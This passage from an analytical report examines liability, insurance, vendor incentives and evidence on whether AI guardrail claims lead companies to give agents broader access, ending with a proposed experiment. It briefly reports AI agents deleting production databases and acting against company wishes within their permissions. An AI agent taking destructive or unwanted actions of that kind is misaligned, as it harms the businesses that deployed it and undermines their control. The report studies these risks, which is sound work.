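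Legislators have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, buyers can use the Act to decide what to ask vendors, but they will get few answers they can enforce. Even afterwards, a breach of these duties could lead to a fine without compensating the company that lost its data. The EU's new product liability rules cover software but compensate only individuals, so businesses can't use them to recover such losses.

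### What insurers will cover

Insurance could pay for a loss that the vendor's contract leaves with the deployer, but some insurers are excluding AI from their ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance, effective January 2026. The broadest lets an insurer refuse claims arising from generative AI, whether for injury, property damage or harms such as defamation.

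These exclusions might not change much for the retailer. A standard US general liability policy covers damage to tangible property, which doesn't include electronic data, so it wouldn't have paid for the order database anyway. A cyber policy is more likely to cover lost data, but some policies pay only after an intrusion or another listed event, and an agent that deletes records with a valid credential hasn't broken in. The retailer should ask its insurer, in writing, whether the policy covers mistakes by software that the retailer authorised. It would also need to ask whether its professional liability policy covers wrong advice that such software gives to customers.

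Dedicated AI insurance ties payment more closely to testing. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering AI liability insurance backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Financial Times reported that the policy wouldn't automatically pay for a single mistake but could pay if a system performed below initial expectations. Someone therefore has to assess the system first to set a baseline. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also launched in 2025, combines insurance with audits against its own standard for AI agents.

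An insurer has more reason than a vendor to find out that a safeguard doesn't work, because the insurer will pay for the failure. A lower premium for using a guardrail would therefore be meaningful evidence that it works, provided the insurer had tested the deployer's configuration. But insurers don't yet have a long record of losses from agents, so their prices are partly guesswork. The policy also might not cover an agent if the deployer widened its permissions after the assessment.

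### Whether vendors have reason to overclaim

A vendor that advertises a strong guardrail can win customers who would otherwise refuse to connect an agent. Cursor, for instance, promotes its sandbox by saying that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than others, and says it set out to eliminate interruptions while improving security. This can benefit customers. But if the vendor gains from a safety claim and the deployer bears the loss when the claim proves wrong, the vendor has little financial reason to test it thoroughly before making it.

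A liability cap can leave a vendor with little financial incentive to improve its guardrail. In an invented example, a retailer pays $4,800 a year for its agent, and each year there is a 2% chance that the guardrail fails and the retailer loses $50,000. The retailer's expected loss is $1,000 a year. If the vendor's liability is capped at 12 months' fees, its expected liability is at most 2% of $4,800, or $96 a year. Better testing would halve the chance of failure and cost the vendor $100 per customer. It would save the retailer $500 a year but save the vendor at most $48, so a vendor that considered only its liability wouldn't do it.

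Reputation can change that result. Let *d* be the reduction in the yearly chance of failure, *K* the most the vendor would have to pay after a failure, and *R* the profit it would lose because customers left or stayed away. An improvement that costs *C* per customer pays for itself if

*C* ≤ *d*·(*K* + *R*).

Here *C* is $100, *d* is 0.01 and *K* is $4,800, so *R* has to be at least $5,200. If most of the fee is profit, losing just the retailer for a little over a year would cost the vendor about that much. Fear of losing customers may well be enough to get vendors to pay for cheap improvements.

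It is less likely to be enough for expensive ones. Suppose another customer pays the same fee but would lose $5 million if the guardrail failed. An improvement costing $1,000 would save that customer $50,000 a year on average, but it would pay for itself for the vendor only if each failure cost the vendor at least $95,200 in lost profit. The customer's loss affects the vendor's calculation only if it makes the failure more public or the contract makes the vendor pay.

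Vendors have responded quickly to some public failures. Replit announced a separation between development and production databases within days, and Railway extended its delay on deletions. The lawyers' article on Mondaq treats Railway's change as proof of where the safeguard should have been from the start. Such fixes protect later customers, though usually only against the failure that has just become public. They also depend on someone complaining publicly, because a company that quietly restores a backup and blames its own configuration does no harm to the vendor's reputation.

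Large customers can negotiate better terms before they sign. Under Anysphere's agreement, a signed order form takes precedence over the standard terms. A bank could use one to require a warranty that a named control blocks named operations, notice before a default changes, permission to test the control, and a higher liability cap. A retailer paying $400 a month probably couldn't negotiate the same warranty, but it would benefit if the bank's tests exposed a weakness and the vendor fixed it for everyone.

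Vendors' published material gives the incentive argument mixed support. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed had no published internal safety results, which fits the argument, although confidentiality could explain some of the gaps. But Anthropic published its filter's failure rate and Cursor admits the limits of its guardrails, which vendors with no reason to be honest wouldn't have done. Both disclosures appear in technical material, however, which the manager who approves an agent's access is less likely to read than the advertising.

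The retailer can test how far its vendor stands behind the claim "destructive actions are blocked" by asking the vendor to include it in the order form, with a list of the blocked operations and a remedy if the agent performs one anyway. The vendor may have good reasons to refuse, such as not knowing what else the agent's credential permits. If it refuses, the retailer shouldn't rely on the claim when setting that credential's permissions.

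## Whether guardrail claims cause companies to grant more access

The manager who gave the retailer's agent write access had read the vendor's claim but might have approved the request without it. No published study appears to have directly tested whether guardrail claims lead companies to give agents more access. The available evidence comes from incidents, surveys on related questions and research on older kinds of assurance.

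### What the evidence would have to show

A guardrail claim widened access if the deployer knew of the claim, relied on it before granting access, and would have granted less without it. Company records can help establish the first two conditions. An access request that quotes the vendor's security page shows that someone read the claim, and a risk register entry from before the approval may show that reviewers lowered the risk score because of it.

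The third condition concerns what the company would have decided without the claim, so the records of a single approval can't settle it. A reviewer may cite a guardrail to justify a decision already made for other reasons. Evidence has to come from comparing similar requests with and without the claim. If reviewers who see the claim approve 60% of requests for write access and reviewers who don't see it approve 45%, the licensing effect is 15 percentage points. But if the claim never causes a reviewer to reject a request they would otherwise have approved, 45 of every 60 approvals made with the claim would have happened without it.

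When a company complains about a vendor's marketing after an incident, the complaint shows only that the company knew of the claim by the time it complained. Jer Crane, for example, quoted Cursor's safety claims only after the deletion at PocketOS. Someone who has just lost data has good reason to look up what the vendor promised, and may sincerely come to believe that the promise influenced their decision to grant access. Complaints are also a skewed sample, because a company that relied on a claim and lost nothing has nothing to complain about, and neither does one that read the claim and refused access.

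### Rival explanations

Companies may give agents wide access for reasons unrelated to what vendors say. Managers may be under pressure to show results from AI. Staff may not know what a credential permits, as Crane says of PocketOS. Or they may know, but issue a broad credential because a narrow one takes longer to set up. A company may also have tested a safeguard and found that it works.

These explanations can be told apart because each predicts that a different change would alter the access granted.

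| Explanation | Change that should alter access | Change that should matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail claim | Showing or hiding the vendor's claim | Testing the guardrail, if the result confirms the claim |
| Pressure to adopt | Setting or removing a deadline or usage target | Showing or hiding the claim |
| Ignorance of the credential | Giving staff a plain list of what it permits | Making narrow credentials quicker to issue |
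| Convenience | Making narrow credentials as quick to issue as broad ones | Giving staff a list of what the credential permits |
| Well-founded confidence | A failed test in the deployer's own configuration | An untested claim |

Well-founded confidence is the hardest explanation to distinguish from the effect of a vendor's claim, since in both cases a safeguard leads the company to grant access. The difference is that a company relying on a test should grant only the access it tested and test again when its systems change. Rabanser and colleagues test whether an agent keeps working after changes as small as reordered data fields or different date formats.

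The explanations can also be true together. For example, a team with a deadline wants access, and the vendor's claim gives the reviewer a reason to record for approving it. The claim would then matter mostly for requests made under pressure, and a study that averaged over all requests could miss much of the effect.

### What company surveys ask

In July 2026, the Harris Poll surveyed 685 chief information officers (CIOs) in eight countries for Dataiku, which sells AI platforms and tools for governing AI. The UK result made headlines, including *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026). Among UK CIOs, 53% reported an incident that had affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries. Dataiku's previous CIO survey included 75 people from the UK. If this one included a similar number, the margin of error for the UK figure would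 be about 11 points either way, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

"Gone rogue" loosely describes what the CIOs reported. According to Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge*, the incidents involved an agent that went against what the company wanted or allowed, but stayed within its "technical parameters". For example, an agent that renewed an unwanted subscription within its spending limit would count. Another 48% of CIOs said they had caught such an agent before it did any harm. Companies had given these agents the access they used, but the press accounts don't mention any question about whether vendors' claims were a reason for giving it.

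The CIOs do report pressure to adopt AI. Wprost's *AI-Agent sprawl*, a Polish press article, says that 87% of them had heard from their chief executive that their job depended on AI results, and that 72% expected budget cuts if there were no results by the end of 2026. It links the UK's high rate of incidents to especially strong pressure there. But in the United Arab Emirates, where all the CIOs reported more pressure from their boards than in 2025 and 93% said their job depended on AI results, only 18% reported an incident with actual impact, the lowest share in the survey. A comparison of eight countries is weak evidence for or against a link between pressure and incidents, and CIOs who fear for their jobs may under-report failures.

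Dataiku's previous CIO survey, which covered 600 people and ended in January 2026, gives more direct evidence of why companies hold AI back. According to CIO Dive, 85% of respondents said that gaps in traceability and explainability had delayed or stopped AI projects before production. This suggests that many companies wait for some kind of assurance, which would have to be true for guardrail claims to cause them to grant more access. It doesn't show that a vendor's claim would be enough assurance.

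Other survey answers suggest that companies deploy AI without feeling assured. In August 2025, the Harris Poll questioned 812 senior data executives at large companies for Dataiku. Frontier Enterprise's *3 in 4 data leaders worry about trust in AI agent deployments* reports that 95% admitted they lacked full visibility into how AI makes decisions, though 86% said AI was part of daily operations. Dayanand's *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* presents the 86% as companies that rely on AI agents for daily work. The difference matters because AI that only summarises reports needs no permission to change anything. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026), based on a survey of 900 chief executives, reports that confidence in deploying agents at scale fell from 41% to 31%, while 87% would stake their job on AI success. That fits the pressure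 explanation, but confirming it would require tracking the access agents received.

Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026* says that CIOs consider "scaling broader access to AI" essential, but only with governance, monitoring and guardrails built in from the start. "Access to AI" most naturally means employees' access to AI tools, so the statement probably doesn't describe the licensing effect, although it appears to. A CIO could agree with it and still refuse to let any agent write to a database.

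Guardrails seem to influence purchases. In *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools*, a 2026 survey by the automation software vendor Jitterbit, 47% of respondents called "AI accountability" the most important factor in evaluating a new tool. The share was two-thirds among the organisations that Jitterbit considers most advanced in using agents. The term covers security, auditability and guardrails, so the answers don't show how much guardrails alone mattered. A buyer may also choose the product with the best guardrails but give it the same permissions as any other. Organisations that use many agents may value accountability because they have already had problems.

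The sponsors of these surveys sell products for the problems the surveys describe. The figures can still show what executives say they worry about and roughly how many admit to incidents. A survey on whether companies rely on guardrail claims would ask respondents about the last agent permission they approved, what evidence they read beforehand, and what they would have approved without it. The answer to the last question would still be a guess about their own behaviour.

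### Cyera's count of damage

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* presents 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells AI security software. If the cases are genuine and distinct, they show that the famous deletions were not isolated accidents and that companies should plan for agents' own mistakes as well as for attacks.

The count of 188 cases doesn't measure reliance on guardrail claims. If 95% of the agents in use came with such a claim and the claims had no effect, about 179 of the cases would still involve a product with advertised guardrails. To find an effect, a researcher would need to compare how much access deployers granted with and without the claims, including in the many deployments where nothing went wrong. A rising count would also be hard to interpret, because it could reflect more agents, wider permissions or better reporting.

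### Website trust seals

Research on older assurances, such as insurance, gives some idea of what to expect, but it often doesn't separate selection, where riskier firms are more likely to seek the assurance, from compensation, where firms take more risk once they have it. Suppose 8% of insured firms suffer a breach each year, compared with 4% of uninsured ones. If the insured firms already had an 8% rate before they bought insurance, the gap is due to selection. If their rate was 4% and doubled afterwards while other firms' rates stayed the same, compensation is the more likely explanation.

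*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. It compared sites with and without a seal among about half a million of the most popular sites. Edelman judged whether a site was trustworthy using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

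Of the 924 sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of seals, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without its seal. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. Only 3 of the 287 sites (1.0%) certified by a rival, BBBOnLine, were untrustworthy, though the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves.

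A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman's counts imply that 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less. Likewise, if vendors with weak guardrails advertise them as often as vendors with strong ones, the advertising can't help a buyer tell which vendors have strong guardrails.

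TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's conclusion when his work first circulated. It said that about 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Its rules concerned privacy, so a site could comply and still send hundreds of emails a week. TRUSTe may well have improved the sites it certified, but they could still have been worse than average afterwards if enough bad sites applied.

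Edelman's result is evidence of selection. He didn't measure how sites behaved before they got the seal, so he couldn't tell whether having it made them less careful. The licensing effect concerns the visitor who hands over an email address because of the seal. Edelman cites related research on comparison-shopping sites, where merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. He also points out that a firm could test this by showing the seal to some visitors at random and comparing sales. TRUSTe's own terms prohibited visitors from relying on its certifications.

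### Cyber insurance and security certificates

A company with cyber insurance might neglect its defences because its insurer will pay for a breach. *Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) used security ratings of large US companies from October 2022 to October 2023 and found that insured firms tended to be riskier and more prone to attack. The paper concludes that insurance was replacing investment in defence, but it raises concerns about both selection and risk compensation. Firms with poor security may have had more reason to buy insurance.

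UK evidence shows the opposite pattern. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, by Cartwright and colleagues, combined a government survey of businesses with interviews of 65 professionals. In its analysis, insured businesses had significantly better cybersecurity, according to the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body. This could also be because careful companies are more likely to buy insurance.

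Marsh's *MythBusters* (2026) describes a better design for separating the two. The insurance broker and the University of St. Gallen used more than ten years of data on Marsh's smaller clients. They grouped companies whose risk had followed similar trends, then checked whether the trends diverged after some of them bought cyber insurance. They found no evidence that buying it increased the risk of a ransomware attack. Marsh sells insurance, and its headline claims that a purchase "doesn't change" the risk, when the study only failed to find a difference. The study also measured attacks rather than precautions, so it would miss a company that became careless but wasn't attacked.

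Companies certified under Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme for basic security measures, don't appear complacent, at least by their own account. In a survey of 606 organisations for the government's evaluation, users of the scheme rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among those that had never been certified, Computer Weekly reports. The government attributes this to greater awareness of risk, but worried companies may also be more likely to apply, and concern doesn't always lead to precautions. The UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* says certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim on their insurance, though careful companies may have been less likely to claim even before certification.

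Studies of American healthcare are less encouraging about certificates. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 hospitals and found that compliance had no effect on actual security in organisations with mature security operations. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) found no link between malicious breaches by insiders and whether a provider had formally declared that it used electronic records as the government required. Neither result suggests that the assurance made anyone more careless.

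Insurers and certifiers can demand precautions in return for the assurance they provide. *Insurance and enterprise*, a study based on interviews with people in the industry, notes that insurers often require customers to reduce risk as a condition of cover, but says that insurance governs "in support of enterprise, not security for its own sake". A guardrail claim also helps a company do something it wants to do, but a buyer can read the claim without taking any precautions. Risk compensation may therefore be stronger among buyers of agents than among insured companies.

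### An experiment a company could run

A large company that reviews hundreds of agent requests could measure the licensing effect. Suppose a bank buys a guardrail for the agents on one of its two platforms. For a year before and a year after the purchase, the bank records the permissions that teams request and those that reviewers approve for similar agents on both platforms. It notes whether each agent can read, change or delete records, how many records the agent can reach, and how much the agent can spend without human approval.

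Say the share of agents with write access rises from 30% to 50% on the platform with the guardrail and from 30% to 42% on the other. The second platform shows how much access would probably have grown anyway, through pressure or better models. The purchase then accounts for

(50 − 30) − (42 − 30) = 8 percentage points.

This comparison assumes that the two platforms would otherwise have changed in the same way. It also counts any access that reviewers granted because they had tested the guardrail, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the claim.

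To do that, the bank could randomise what reviewers see after the purchase. Every file would describe the task, the product and the credential's exact permissions. A third of the files would also contain the vendor's claim, another third would contain the results of the bank's own test, and the rest would contain neither. Reviewers would record a provisional decision, which the bank would compare across the three groups. They would then receive all the information before making the final decision, so nobody would have to approve live access without it.

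If the claim raised approvals from 40% to 55%, the bank would need about 170 requests in each group, or about 510 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller company could get more decisions by asking several reviewers to judge the same past requests, but those decisions would be less realistic, and the analysis would have to account for each reviewer's habits.

If the group that saw only the claim approved more requests, or approved broader access, that would support the licensing effect. The evidence would be stronger if approvals still rose in files where the claim was irrelevant, such as a claim about filtering offensive language in a request for permission to delete customer records. If only the test results raised approvals, that would support well-founded confidence. If approvals were about equal in all three groups but rose whenever a team had a deadline, pressure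 would be the better explanation.

If the reviewers already knew the claim from advertising, finding no difference wouldn't count against the effect, so the bank should ask them afterwards what they knew. Teams may also request more access because they expect the guardrail to satisfy reviewers. The randomised part would miss this, but the comparison of requests before and after the purchase could detect it. The bank should also record how long reviewers spend on each file and how often staff later check the agent's work, because a claim could make people less careful without changing any permissions.
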